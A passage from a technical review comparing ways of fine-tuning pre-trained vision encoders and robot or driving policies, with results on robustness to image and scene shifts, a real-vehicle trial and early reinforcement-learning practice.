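An older and smaller driving model, TCP, repaired itself almost completely under the 60% crop. The remaining loss was 1.3% of the full-view improvement.

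All of these results are open-loop. In closed-loop simulation, the same crop raised the share of routes with a collision from 7% to 40% for untuned TCP and from 0% to 20% for untuned SimLingo. Both still covered about as much of their routes as before, so measuring only progress would not have revealed the added collisions. The researchers did not drive the tuned versions with cropped cameras, so the small errors in the table don't show that those versions would be safe.

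### Accuracy can improve before robustness does

Huang and colleagues next varied the amount of local data. They took a version of the driving model TransFuser trained only in a simulator and fine-tuned it on 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 real frames from the target cities. Their reference was a TransFuser trained on real driving.

The average distance between the planned and the actual position two seconds ahead fell from 8.0 m before tuning to 1.4 m with 20,000 frames, and each increase in data reduced it. The plans also became steadier. The researchers measured this by comparing consecutive plans for the same future moment, which should agree. If $m(0)$ is the disagreement before tuning, $m(N)$ the disagreement after $N$ frames and $m_{\text{ref}}$ that of the reference model, the share of the gap that tuning closed is

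$$\frac{m(0) - m(N)}{m(0) - m_{\text{ref}}}.$$

With 20,000 frames it reached 75%, and a second training run gave nearly the same result.

Fine-tuning made the model less robust to poor images. After 1,000 frames, darkening an image moved the model's plan 2.4 times as far as before tuning, and compressing it moved the plan 3.4 times as far. Both shifts were still larger than before tuning after 20,000 frames. The error on clear images had fallen by 1,000 frames, so a builder who stopped there and checked only that error could have released the model without noticing that it had become more sensitive to darkened and compressed images. Training the head first, which Kumar and colleagues recommend to prevent feature distortion, multiplied the shifts at 1,000 frames by a further 1.6 to 2.

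ReCogDrive, tuned with its encoder frozen, showed no such rise. The table gives each measure as a multiple of its value before tuning.

| Measure | 1,000 frames | 5,000 frames | 20,000 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to darkening | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Response to compression | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Position error, all frames | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Position error, turns | 1.15 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
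| Response to losing the image | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

The apparent gain in robustness in the first two rows could arise because the tuned model relies less on its cameras, which would also make it react less to darkness. To check, the researchers replaced every camera image with plain grey and measured how far the plan moved. The tuned model's plan moved about half as far as the original's, so it had come to rely less on the image and more on information such as the car's own speed. Repeating the smallest run with a different random seed suggested that chance alone could lower this ratio to about 0.71, so the drop is convincing only for the two larger datasets.

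With 1,000 frames, ReCogDrive's average error fell while its error on turns rose. Most driving is straight, so the average did not reflect the worse turns. The two models also differ in architecture, pre-training and tuning method, so comparing them doesn't show that freezing the encoder prevents the rise in sensitivity.

### Earlier results with small datasets

Robot researchers had seen small datasets cause trouble a few years earlier. In *Where are we in the search for an Artificial Visual Cortex*, Majumdar, Yadav and colleagues (2023) introduced VC-1, a 307-million-parameter encoder pre-trained to fill in hidden parts of images. Most of its 5.6 million training images were frames from first-person video. The researchers compared the frozen encoder with joint fine-tuning and with a method they call MAE adaptation. In MAE adaptation, they trained the encoder further on the same fill-in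 task with images from the new domain, then froze it and trained the policy. This method uses local images but not the recorded actions.

| Benchmark | Training data | Frozen | Joint fine-tuning | MAE adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adroit (dexterous hand) | Few demonstrations | 59.3 | 15.9 | 72.0 |
| MetaWorld (robot arm) | Few demonstrations | 88.8 | 22.7 | 96.0 |
| DMControl (simple bodies) | Few demonstrations | 66.9 | 6.7 | 80.9 |
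| TriFinger (three-fingered hand) | Few demonstrations | 71.7 | 70.9 | 80.6 |
| ObjectNav (finding objects) | Many demonstrations | 60.3 | 67.7 | 57.4 |
| ImageNav (finding a pictured place) | Large-scale reinforcement learning | 70.3 | 81.6 | 67.0 |
| Mobile Pick (moving and grasping) | Large-scale reinforcement learning | 63.2 | 74.0 | 62.4 |

Joint fine-tuning improved performance on all three benchmarks with plenty of data but badly hurt it on three of the four with little. Majumdar and colleagues suspect overfitting, because a very large encoder was being fine-tuned on at most 50,000 frames. MAE adaptation helped on every benchmark with few demonstrations and slightly hurt performance on the others. A builder with a small dataset might therefore use MAE adaptation to adapt the encoder to the new site's appearance without updating all of its weights based on a few recorded actions.

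On real robots, the differences were smaller and less certain. Across four robot-arm tasks with ten trials each, the success rate was 70% with the frozen encoder, 67.5% with joint fine-tuning and 85% with MAE adaptation. On a real TriFinger, joint fine-tuning did best, while MAE adaptation was no better than freezing. There were only 300 images from that robot, probably too few for the fill-in task.

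The number of frames only partly explains the collapse. Hansen, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *On Pre-Training for Visuo-Motor Control*, found that the outcome of tuning on 100 demonstrations per task could depend on data augmentation, which creates altered copies of the training images. They shifted each image a few pixels in a random direction. The table shows success on Adroit.

| Encoder | Frozen | Tuned | Tuned with augmentation |
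|---|---|---|---|
| PVR | 52.9% | 50.5% | 65.0% |
| R3M | 64.0% | 55.5% | 80.5% |
| MVP | 44.0% | 18.7% | 31.1% |
| Small network without pre-training | – | 19.4% | 63.1% |

With augmentation, tuning beat freezing for PVR and R3M, but not for MVP, the only transformer of the three. Hansen and colleagues suggest that transformers are harder to optimise. VC-1 is also a transformer, which may have contributed to its collapse.

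The paper attributes the gains from tuning to a domain gap. The encoders were trained on real photographs and videos, while most control benchmarks are simulated, so even a small network trained from scratch with data augmentation could compete with the pre-trained encoders. The advantage of pre-training depended on the amount of data. On DMControl, frozen encoders did slightly better than training from scratch with 10 demonstrations but worse with 100. All methods became much worse with fewer demonstrations, which suggests that learning the right movements was more of an obstacle than learning visual features.

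Silwal, Yadav and colleagues (2023) studied these questions on real robots in *What Do We Learn from a Large-Scale Study of Pre-Trained Visual Representations*. They trained policies on 30 to 150 real demonstrations for four tasks, with two sizes of VC-1. The averages below are recalculated from the four task scores, because the paper's own averages divide each total by five.

| VC-1 on real robots | Smaller encoder | Larger encoder |
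|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 71% | 56% |
| Frozen, with augmentation | 57% | 50% |
| Tuned | 47% | 56% |
| Tuned, with augmentation | 73% | 59% |

Augmentation hurt the frozen encoders and helped the tuned ones. A tuned encoder may learn to ignore small shifts and colour changes, while a frozen one passes them all on to the policy head. But the best tuned version beat the best frozen version by only two or three points. With three training runs and 10 to 12 trials per run, that difference is too small to justify tuning.

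Silwal and colleagues also tried to avoid collecting real data. They built simulated copies of the workspaces, matched the objects and approximate camera position, and trained the same policies on simulated demonstrations. On the real arm, every version of VC-1 failed every attempt to reach a target or pick up a bottle, with or without tuning. A frozen VC-1 had scored 97% on the reaching task when its policy was trained on real demonstrations. Tuning helped somewhat with pushing a cube, raising scores from 2–6% to 11–23%.

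Navigation was the exception. A wheeled robot trained in simulation on scans of 800 buildings to find the place shown in a picture reached its goal in nine out of ten trials in an apartment it had never seen. Some frozen encoders and some fine-tuned ones achieved this success rate. Simulated training can therefore work without any data from the site if it covers enough real-world variety, but a simulated copy of one workspace was a poor substitute for a few dozen real demonstrations.

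### Can a builder estimate how much data is needed?

A builder would like to know how much data from the deployment site fine-tuning needs before collecting it. *FlowEval* (Zhang, Yakunin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that needs only a small set of successful demonstrations and no training. It works for policies that use flow matching, which turns random numbers into an action through a series of small corrections.

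Let $A^*$ be the demonstrated action and $\varepsilon$ the random starting point. The ideal correction runs along the line between them, $u = \varepsilon - A^*$, which the policy follows backwards. FlowEval starts the policy at $\varepsilon$, takes the correction $\hat u$ that it predicts, and computes

$$\lVert \hat u - u\rVert^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\hat u \cdot u}{\lVert\hat u\rVert\,\lVert u\rVert}.$$

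The first number is the size of the error, and the second is the cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two corrections point the same way. For example, if $\varepsilon = (1, 0)$ and $A^* = (0, 1)$, then $u = (1, -1)$. A model that predicts $(1, 0)$ instead has an error of 1 and a cosine similarity of about 0.71. If the model already fits the new site well, its corrections should agree with the demonstrations before any tuning.

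In tests on four families of robot models, the scores differed clearly between settings that a model had met in pre-training and settings that it had not. To find out whether the scores also predict the benefit of more data, the researchers tuned models on 50, 150 and 500 demonstrations for each of 17 simulated kitchen tasks. They then fitted the success rate $R$ with

$$R = \beta_0 + \beta_1 L + \beta_2 m + \beta_3 L m,$$

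where $L$ is the logarithm of the number of demonstrations and $m$ is the FlowEval score before tuning, both measured from their averages. If $\beta_3$ is not zero, the benefit of extra demonstrations depends on the score.

The two models that were new to these kitchens showed opposite patterns, and $\beta_3$ was statistically significant for both. Tasks with a higher initial cosine similarity gained more from extra data with π0.5 ($\beta_3 = 0.47$) but less with GR00T-N1.5 ($\beta_3 = -5.5$). A builder with a third model therefore could not tell whether a low similarity calls for more demonstrations or means that they will help little.

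The π0.5 result is also fragile. Tasks that already succeed often after 50 demonstrations have less room to improve, and once Zhang and colleagues accounted for this, $\beta_3$ fell to 0.26 and was no longer significant. They found no significant effect in two models that had already trained on these kitchens, which they take as a sign that the score matters specifically under distribution shift. But the estimate for one of those models was 0.28, close to the adjusted 0.26 for π0.5, so the contrast between the models is weak.

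More data didn't always help. Training of GR00T-N1.5 collapsed on five of the 17 tasks with 500 demonstrations, compared with one task with 150. These runs updated the vision encoder and the language model as well as the policy head. The collapses followed sudden jumps in the training loss, so the training settings are a more likely cause than the demonstrations. Because of the collapses, the researchers left the 500-demonstration runs out of their main analysis for that model, so its result rests on two amounts of data.

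FlowEval also needs the original commands from each demonstration. When the researchers instead reconstructed the commands from the arm's measured positions, many became almost indistinguishable from holding still, and for one model the test no longer separated familiar from unfamiliar settings. FlowEval can help show that a site is unfamiliar, but it can't yet predict whether 50 or 500 demonstrations will be enough, which Zhang and colleagues leave to future work.

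Some newer robot models need no fine-tuning data for certain tasks. According to Zhang and colleagues, Generalist's Gen-1.5 can learn a task from a single demonstration included in its input, and DreamZero and Skild's S1 can learn one from a video. But the robot must have the same body and take the same kind of commands as in pre-training, and Generalist reports that skills learned this way are more brittle than skills learned by fine-tuning.

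### Local tuning on a real vehicle

Huang and colleagues tested their whole procedure on a full-size electric van. Its factory camera had a 24.7° field of view, but even the least demanding camera-based model needed 64°, so they added wide-angle cameras. They also required each plan to be ready within 1.2 seconds of the camera image it was based on. The two models with the highest benchmark scores were too slow, one by only 4 milliseconds, and neither finished any of its five trips along a 143-metre route with one right turn. The three models that met both requirements finished four, five and five trips.

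One of the successful models was LTF, a camera-only relative of TransFuser that uses a front view and two side views. The researchers tuned it on 2,667 samples from three manually driven trips, about 22 minutes of driving, and tested it offline on a fourth trip. The tuned model did better on every offline check. The average error of its planned path fell from 1.12 m to between 0.84 and 0.88 m across three training runs, and the improvement held at places more than 30 metres from any training position. Darkened and compressed images disturbed the tuned model less than the untuned one. Tuning hardly changed its response to a blank image, so it was still using the cameras.

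On the road, the original LTF finished all five of its trips, and the tuned version finished neither of its two. Both times, it drifted steadily to the right on the straight, and the safety driver took over as it entered the turn, after 70.8 and 73.2 metres. The driver did not know which version was running.

Seven trips on one short route is a small sample. If tuning had made no difference, there would still be a 1 in 21 chance that both failures happened with the tuned version. The two failures were nearly identical, which makes bad luck less plausible, but they are also less informative than two independent failures on different roads would have been. The trial is good evidence that this model was unfit for release, but it tells us little about how often local tuning does harm.

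The cause of the drift is unknown. The tuned policy may have had a small, uncorrected bias to one side, because the hand-driven trips probably contained few examples of a car returning to its lane. The recordings also lacked labels for the map and other road users, so the researchers tuned the model only on the path it should follow. Either problem could have weakened the policy without damaging the encoder. The trial did not include a version tuned with a frozen encoder, which would have helped to show whether encoder damage contributed to the drift.

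## Which fine-tuning methods keep more of the pre-trained model's robustness?

A builder can compromise between freezing the encoder and training it freely by restricting its training, so that it learns what the task requires but loses less of what it already had. The methods for this limit which weights change, limit how far the weights move, average the old and new weights after training, or change what the agent trains on. Most of them beat ordinary fine-tuning under unseen shifts in their developers' tests, but other researchers who repeated the comparisons often found much smaller gains, and sometimes none.

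### Restricting which weights change

An adapter is a small trainable network inserted into a frozen one. Sharma, Fantacci and colleagues (2023), in *Lossless Adaptation of Pretrained Vision Models for Robotic Manipulation*, used adapters to teach frozen image encoders the details that robot control requires. If a pre-trained layer turns the input $x$ into $g(x)$, the layer and its adapter together output

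$$g(x) + W_{\text{up}}\,h(W_{\text{down}}\,x).$$

The matrix $W_{\text{down}}$ compresses the features into a much shorter list, $h$ is a simple non-linear function, and $W_{\text{up}}$ expands the result back to full size. Both matrices start close to zero, so the encoder's output is almost unchanged at first. Training updates the adapters and the policy head, while the original weights stay fixed.

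Sharma and colleagues added one adapter at the input of a vision transformer, six among its middle layers and a small network on top. Together, the adapters made the model about 1% larger. Across 35 manipulation tasks, frozen features performed worse than full fine-tuning, especially on complex tasks with widely varying starting positions, and the adapters closed most of the gap.

The adaptation is "lossless" because removing the adapters restores the original encoder exactly. This lets a robot use one encoder for many tasks. But while the adapters are attached, the policy head receives the altered features, and the method does not ensure that they are as robust as the original ones.

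LoRA instead changes existing weight matrices, but only in a limited way. It replaces a matrix $W_0$ with

$$W_0 + BA,$$

where $B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ only $r$ rows. Training updates $B$ and $A$, and $B$ starts at zero. A matrix with 2,048 rows and columns has about 4.2 million weights, while $B$ and $A$ with $r = 16$ have 65,536 between them, or 1.6% as many. After training, the builder can add $BA$ to $W_0$, so the tuned model need not be slower.

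LoRA limits the number of directions in which a matrix can change, but not the size of the change, so it can still distort features badly. In *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* (Dalal, Patel and colleagues, 2026), a small VLA trained using LoRA with $r = 64$ lost 94% of its accuracy on questions about images within 10,000 steps of ordinary behaviour cloning. This agrees with the earlier finding in *AEGIS* that LoRA delays forgetting without stopping it.

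A builder can also choose which original layers to train. *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* (2022) found that the best choice for image classifiers depends on the shift. With a little data from the new conditions, training only the first layers worked best for blurred or noisy images, and training only the last layers worked best when the relation between features and labels had changed. By analogy, the builder might tune the dish-sorting arm's early layers for a new lamp and its later layers for a new layout. But these results apply to known shifts, so the builder can't use them to decide which layers to protect from a shift that the data don't contain.

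Giving each part its own learning rate is a less rigid option. *Latent RL Priors for Data-Efficient Dexterous Manipulation* tests this on a simulated arm and hand. The policy combines a DINOv2 encoder with an action decoder pre-trained on 100,000 simulated runs with objects of varied shapes, sizes and densities. The researchers varied the learning rate of one part while freezing the other. As mentioned earlier, small encoder updates helped. This benefit appeared when the hand had to align an object to within 1.5 cm, but was less consistent with a tolerance of 5 cm. Updating the decoder did not help at any learning rate they tried, and larger updates made precise alignment worse.

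The frozen decoder also kept some robustness to changes in object mass, even though the visual demonstrations included only one mass per task. With a 5 kg door, the policy succeeded in 32.6% of attempts, compared with 12.9% for a fully fine-tuned π0.5, although the two did about equally well at the original mass. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of freezing, because π0.5 never received the decoder's training on varied objects. But it does show that the policy head can be the part worth protecting if it was pre-trained on the relevant variation.

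### Restricting how far the weights move

Instead of fixing some weights, a builder can let them all change but penalise them for moving far from their starting values $\theta_0$. The L2-SP method adds the squared distance to the task loss:

$$L(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2.$$

Ordinary weight decay, by contrast, pulls the weights towards zero, which can erase what pre-training taught them.

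In the earlier mug example, joint fine-tuning distorted the encoder weight $b_1$. Adding the penalty to $b_1$ changes the loss to $(vb_1-1)^2 + \frac{\lambda}{2}(b_1-1)^2$. Both terms are zero only at $b_1 = 1$ and $v = 1$, so training that runs long enough now gives the right answer for every height. But the penalty also preserves faults in the pre-trained features. If pre-training had left $b_1$ at 0.5, the penalty would pull it back to 0.5, and the policy would output twice the right height.

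Projection sets a hard limit on the distance instead. The builder chooses a radius $\gamma$, and training pulls the weights back whenever an update $\tilde\theta$ takes them outside it:

$$\theta = \theta_0 + \frac{\tilde\theta-\theta_0}{\max\!\left(1,\ \lVert\tilde\theta-\theta_0\rVert/\gamma\right)}.$$

With a radius of 2, an update that would end at distance 5 is scaled back to distance 2 in the same direction. Updates that end within the radius are unchanged.

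MAPS, the method of Huang and colleagues mentioned earlier, adjusts the restriction during training and makes it stronger for vision than for language. Suppose an update increases a layer's distance from its starting weights from $d_{\text{old}}$ to $d_{\text{new}}$. MAPS then changes the updated weights $\tilde\theta$ to

$$\tilde\theta - \lambda_k\,\frac{d_{\text{new}}-d_{\text{old}}}{d_{\text{new}}}\,(\tilde\theta-\theta_0).$$

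If the distance grew from 4 to 5, $\lambda_k = 1$ brings it back to 4 and $\lambda_k = 0.5$ to 4.5. MAPS makes this correction only when the gradient indicates that moving still further out would raise the task loss. The strength depends on the layer's position $k$ among the $n$ pre-trained layers, counted from the DINOv2 encoder through SigLIP to the end of the language model:

$$\lambda_k = \lambda_{\max}\left(1-\frac{k-1}{n-1}\right).$$

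The first vision layer gets the full strength and the last language layer none. New parts, such as the policy head, train freely.

On the SimplerEnv shifts, a uniform restriction raised MiniVLA-OFT's success rate from 8.9% to 13.6%, and MAPS raised it to 35.8%. This supports treating the layers differently, but MAPS's schedule may matter less, since freezing DINOv2 was enough to reach 33.6%.

Huang and colleagues also trained MiniVLA-OFT on 600 demonstrations of four tasks with a real Franka arm. In the shifted versions, they replaced a Coke can with a Red Bull can, raised a block, changed the colours of two cups and used a different laptop. Each average comes from 40 trials.

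| Training | Familiar scenes | Shifted scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 40.0% | 22.5% |
| MAPS | 72.5% | 52.5% |

MAPS raised success by about 30 points in both familiar and shifted scenes, so the drop between them stayed about the same. It seems to have helped the policy learn the tasks better in general, more than it protected the policy from shift. The ordinary policy had a lot of room to improve, since it never stacked the cups even in the familiar scene.

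### A penalty on the vision encoder alone

After tuning on a narrow set of demonstrations, a VLA may keep repeating the trained task whatever instruction it is given. Huang, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Lock-In*, call this lock-in and propose DeLock, which applies the squared-distance penalty only to the vision encoder and trains the language model and the action part with LoRA.

DeLock also changes how the policy chooses actions after training. At each of the policy's flow-matching steps, DeLock computes one correction for the instruction used in training, $u_{\text{old}}$, and one for the new instruction, $u_{\text{new}}$, and combines them:

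$$u = u_{\text{old}} + w\,(u_{\text{new}}-u_{\text{old}}).$$

Suppose the trained instruction gives a correction of 1.0 to the right, and "put the left cup in the box" gives 0.7, still to the right because of the bias from training. The method multiplies the difference between the two corrections by $w$. With $w = 1$, the arm follows the new instruction's biased correction of 0.7. With $w = 4$, the correction is $1.0 - 4 \times 0.3 = -0.2$, which is to the left.

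The researchers fine-tuned π0.5 on 100 demonstrations for each of four simulated tasks and 80 for each of four real ones. They then moved objects to new positions, named a different object or colour, or named a target in a different place. The table shows the total successes for each type of change.

| Vision encoder | New positions (of 40) | Different object or colour (of 60) | Different target location (of 80) |
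|---|---|---|---|
| Trained freely | 13 | 18 | 0 |
| Frozen | 20 | 43 | 25 |
| Trained with the penalty | 31 | 55 | 51 |
| Trained with the penalty, no contrast between instructions | 32 | 50 | 0 |

This experiment compares freezing with joint fine-tuning by testing the same model with its encoder trained freely, frozen, or restrained by a penalty. Freezing beat free training under all three kinds of change, and the penalty beat freezing. All versions did well on the trained instructions, so a test in familiar conditions would have shown little difference between them. The contrast between instructions was essential for redirecting the arm to a new location, but it did not help there when the encoder was trained freely, because it can only amplify a difference that the model still detects.

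DeLock needs both instructions in advance and runs the policy twice at each correction step. It also depends on the new instruction being meaningful. When the researchers replaced "right plate" with the misspelling "write plate", the arm went back to the left plate it had been trained on.

### Holding the features in place

Dalal and colleagues restrict the model's features instead of its weights. During training, a frozen copy of the vision-language model processes the same images and instructions, and the loss includes the average squared difference between the two models' features:

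$$L_{\text{anchor}} = \frac{1}{MNd}\sum_{u=1}^{M}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\left(H_u[i,j]-H_u^{0}[i,j]\right)^2.$$

Here $H_u[i,j]$ is the $j$-th of $d$ features for the $i$-th piece of image or text at layer $u$, and $H_u^0$ holds the frozen copy's features. There are $M$ layers and $N$ pieces. Kachaev and colleagues used a similar term but compared features at a single layer with those of a separate vision model.

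The restriction allows the weights to change a lot as long as the features barely change. But it compares features only on the tuning images, so it only indirectly constrains what the model computes on images from a second kitchen.

Their full method, Anchor-Align, also trains the model to predict a word for each demonstrated movement from the same image it uses to choose the action. A program generates these labels by converting each movement into one of six words, such as "left" or "up". Dalal and colleagues used VLA-Adapter to compare several methods, including their re-implementation of MAPS, on LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-PRO. LIBERO-PRO rewords instructions, replaces objects or swaps their positions.

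| Method | LIBERO-PRO average | Swapped positions only | LIBERO-Plus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 61.0% | 2.3% | 85.1% |
| Whole vision-language model frozen | 43.1% | 0.0% | 59.9% |
| MAPS | 64.9% | 11.6% | 86.3% |
| Anchor-Align | 71.9% | 22.6% | 90.3% |

Holding the features in place accounted for much of the gain. Without the movement words, the method still scored 68.1% on LIBERO-PRO and 87.3% on LIBERO-Plus. But scrambling the words, so that "forward" became "right", lowered the LIBERO-PRO score to 61.4%, cancelling almost the entire benefit of holding the features in place. Even the full method failed more than three-quarters of the tests with swapped positions.

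On a real arm, the researchers trained another VLA to put a green mug on a plate, then asked for a pink mug in an unfamiliar layout. The ordinary policy still picked up the green mug in 90% of 20 trials. The policy trained with Anchor-Align picked up the pink mug every time, but placed it on the plate in only 40% of trials. Its features still distinguished the colours, but that was not enough for the arm to reliably reach a plate in a new position.

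### Averaging the weights after training

Yadav, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging*, let ordinary fine-tuning run its course and correct the result afterwards. Their method, RETAIN, averages each weight's value before and after tuning:

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{pre}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{ft}}.$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the pre-trained policy, and setting $\alpha = 1$ gives the fine-tuned one. The averaged policy is the same size as either one and runs at the same speed.

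Averaging the starting and tuned weights requires a pre-trained policy that can already control the robot. In the mug example, the policy head starts at zero, so an equal average gives $b_1 \approx 1.136$ and $v \approx 0.393$. The policy would then cover only 45% of the distance to a mug at the trained height. Yadav and colleagues started from π0-FAST-DROID, which had already learned from DROID and other robot data.

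They tuned it on 50 demonstrations of wiping a whiteboard and, separately, on 100 demonstrations of putting a plate in a dish rack, with each set recorded in a single set-up. They then changed the backgrounds, objects and camera views. Each policy had ten trials per scene, with partial credit for steps such as picking up the eraser. Ordinary tuning and its common variants scored about 70–80% in the familiar scenes and 30–50% on average in the new ones. In the new scenes, RETAIN scored more than 60% on the plate task and close to 80% on the whiteboard task, about as high as in the familiar whiteboard scene. RETAIN also did as well as the original policy on 44 other tasks.

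The researchers chose $\alpha$ from 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 by testing each value in one shifted scene, then used the chosen value in two others. Anyone using this method therefore needs at least one unfamiliar scene for testing, but doesn't need to train on it. The best values on the real robot were 0.5 and 0.75. In LIBERO they were 0.7 to 0.9, and averages too close to the pre-trained policy almost always failed at the new task.

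Training less does not have the same effect as averaging. A lower learning rate preserved more of the old tasks but gave worse results in new scenes. The weights also followed a winding path during tuning, so the average was not close to any point on that path. Yadav and colleagues don't know why averaging helps. One hypothesis from earlier research is that training stops near the edge of a region of good solutions and averaging moves the weights towards its centre.

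RETAIN's benefit depends on what the policy learned in pre-training. In a comparison of three versions, its advantage in new scenes grew with the amount of robot data in pre-training, while results in familiar scenes changed little.

### Does vision or language need more protection?

Yadav and colleagues also gave the vision encoder, language model and action part separate values of $\alpha$. In simulation, the language model's value mattered most. Averaging only the language model, with the other two parts left fully tuned, worked about as well across three LIBERO tasks as averaging all three. On the task they examined most closely, the best value for the language model was 0.8, which keeps most of its fine-tuning. Freezing the language model during training was one of the variants that did badly in new scenes on the real robot.

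This seems to contradict MAPS and DeLock, which hold the vision encoder most tightly. The starting models may explain part of the difference. MAPS began with a vision-language model that had never controlled a robot, while RETAIN's vision encoder had already adapted to robot images, so further tuning may have changed it less. DeLock also began with a trained robot policy, but LoRA already restrained its language model, leaving the vision encoder as the only pre-trained part that could change without limit. In both cases, it helped to restrain a large part of the model that would otherwise have trained freely. No one has tested this explanation by applying all three methods to the same model.

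### Changing the training signal

Co-training mixes data from pre-training into the new task's data. If a share $p$ of each batch is old, the average loss becomes

$$(1-p)\,L_{\text{new}} + p\,L_{\text{old}}.$$

Yadav and colleagues co-trained policies by mixing pre-training data into the fine-tuning data, using 20% pre-training data on the real robot and 50% in simulation. Co-training almost always helped the policy stay able to do its old tasks, but it did not reliably help with the new task in new scenes. Averaging the weights of a co-trained policy worked better than either method alone in almost all of their tests. Co-training requires access to the pre-training data, which companies often don't release.

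Mixing in general questions about images is easier because such data are public. Dalal and colleagues combined this with knowledge insulation, which stops the loss on actions from updating the vision-language model. The resulting policy scored 48.5% on LIBERO-PRO and 72.4% on LIBERO-Plus, below ordinary fine-tuning on both. They suggest that questions about unrelated images don't connect the model's knowledge to the robot's movements. But the insulation may have caused the low scores instead, since it also kept the model from learning what control requires.

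*APT* (2026) reports that insulation isn't necessary if the action part is trained first. Its method trains that part on images and movements, then adds language. Also fine-tuning the vision-language model in the later stage improved success with unfamiliar instructions on most groups of tasks. π0 and OpenVLA, which weren't prepared this way, scored 0% when either the task or the layout changed. These results fit the earlier reasoning for training the policy head first.

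*RAFT* describes another two-stage method. Gemini 3.1 Pro first annotates the robot's demonstrations with the relevant objects, the points to grasp and the path of the gripper. The builder then trains LoRA matrices in the vision encoder and language model to predict these annotations. In the second stage, the builder freezes the LoRA matrices and the vision encoder, so the action loss can't overwrite what the LoRA matrices have learned, and trains the language model and action part on the demonstrated movements.

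With 50 demonstrations on a real DROID arm, RAFT and ordinary fine-tuning had similar success rates in the familiar scene, 63% and 60%. With new object colours, added clutter or a different tabletop, RAFT succeeded in 75.0% of 68 trials and ordinary fine-tuning in 27.9%. Unlike the MAPS result, this gain appeared almost entirely under shift.

The simulated experiments help separate the causes. Each average covers 530 trials of picking up and placing an object, in familiar and shifted conditions.

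| Training | Average success |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 79.62% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, vision encoder frozen | 79.62% |
| Annotations and movements learned together | 63.21% |
| RAFT, LoRA matrices still trainable in the second stage | 73.96% |
| RAFT | 83.21% |

Freezing the vision encoder therefore can't explain RAFT's gain in simulation. The order of training mattered more. The annotations reduced success when the policy learned them together with the movements, or when the second stage could change the LoRA matrices. But RAFT had only 19 more successes than ordinary tuning in 530 trials. The researchers didn't run the frozen-vision control on the real robots, where RAFT's advantage was far larger, so freezing may have contributed there.

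### What each method needs and where it fails

| Method | What it needs beyond the demonstrations | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Nothing | Did not prevent forgetting on its own |
| MAPS | A setting for the strength of the restriction | Small gains on policies that were already strong |
| DeLock | The trained and new instructions, and twice the computation per correction | Redirecting the arm failed if the encoder had trained freely |
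| Anchor-Align | A frozen copy of the model during training | Most tests with swapped positions |
| RETAIN | A capable pre-trained policy and a shifted scene for choosing $\alpha$ | New instructions |
| Co-training | Pre-training data | New scenes, unless combined with averaging |
| RAFT | Annotations and an extra training stage | No gain with only 25 demonstrations |

Huang and colleagues found RETAIN's weakness with new instructions in their DeLock experiments. RETAIN succeeded in 24 of 40 trials with new object positions, but in only 9 of 60 with a different object or colour and 3 of 80 with a different target location. It mostly repeated the trained movement. Yadav and colleagues' earlier tests could not have revealed the weakness because they changed the scene but kept the instruction.

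*RAFT* also compares RETAIN and DeLock with ordinary fine-tuning, and neither had a clear advantage over it. In simulated pick-and-place, ordinary fine-tuning averaged 80%, RETAIN 79% and DeLock 74%. On a real two-armed robot that had to open a box and put an object inside, ordinary fine-tuning reached 35%, RETAIN 29%, DeLock 36% and RAFT 70%.

The experimental setup may have put both RETAIN and DeLock at a disadvantage. The researchers ran RETAIN with $\alpha = 0.9$, which keeps only a tenth of the pre-trained weights' values, whereas Yadav and colleagues had used 0.5 or 0.75 on their real robot. DeLock's contrast between instructions is meant for a change of target, but most of these tests changed the scene or reworded the same request. A builder who adopts one of these methods should therefore tune its settings on their own robot and compare it there with ordinary fine-tuning, using a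 scene and an instruction that aren't in the demonstrations.

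## What changes when the agent learns from its own trials after deployment?

Demonstrations mostly show a task going well. If the dish-sorting arm knocks over a mug in the second kitchen, it faces a mug lying on its side, which no demonstrator had a reason to record. Practice supplies such situations because the arm makes mistakes, and with reinforcement learning the arm can learn which recovery attempts succeed. But practice often makes a good policy worse before it makes it better, and a single reward per attempt provides little information for training a large encoder. For these reasons, many designs restrict what the agent can change. In most experiments, the agent practises in simulation before running on a robot.

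### What practice adds to demonstrations

Behaviour cloning treats every recorded action as right, whereas reinforcement learning weights each action the agent tried by its advantage $A_t$, an estimate of how much better it turned out than expected. A common loss is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A_t \log \pi(a_t \mid o_t, \ell)\Big].$$

Minimising it makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative advantage less likely.

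*What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of training on OpenVLA. A simulated arm had to put an object into a receptacle. Training varied the table, the object and the starting positions. The tests added unfamiliar tables, textures, objects, receptacles, instruction wordings and arm poses, and sometimes moved the object during the attempt.

Reinforcement learning did much better than imitation when the positions or poses changed, and moderately better with new objects and instructions. With new tables and textures, the two did about equally well. This makes sense if practice mainly exposes the agent to new situations that its own movements create. A bad movement puts the gripper somewhere new but doesn't change the colour of the table, so practice in one kitchen teaches the agent little about how another will look.

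The study covers only one kind of task, and training took about 42 hours on one data-centre GPU, even though a warm-up on 140 demonstrations roughly halved the number of simulated steps. *VLA-RFT* (2025) describes a less compute-intensive alternative, which trains the policy inside a learned model that predicts the next camera images. The policy beat strong imitation baselines after fewer than 400 training steps and stayed robust under perturbed conditions.

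### Why performance often drops at first

Many reinforcement-learning algorithms train a critic, a network that estimates the value $Q(s,a)$, which is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$. The policy then shifts towards actions with high estimated values, which is dangerous if the critic is wrong about situations missing from its data.

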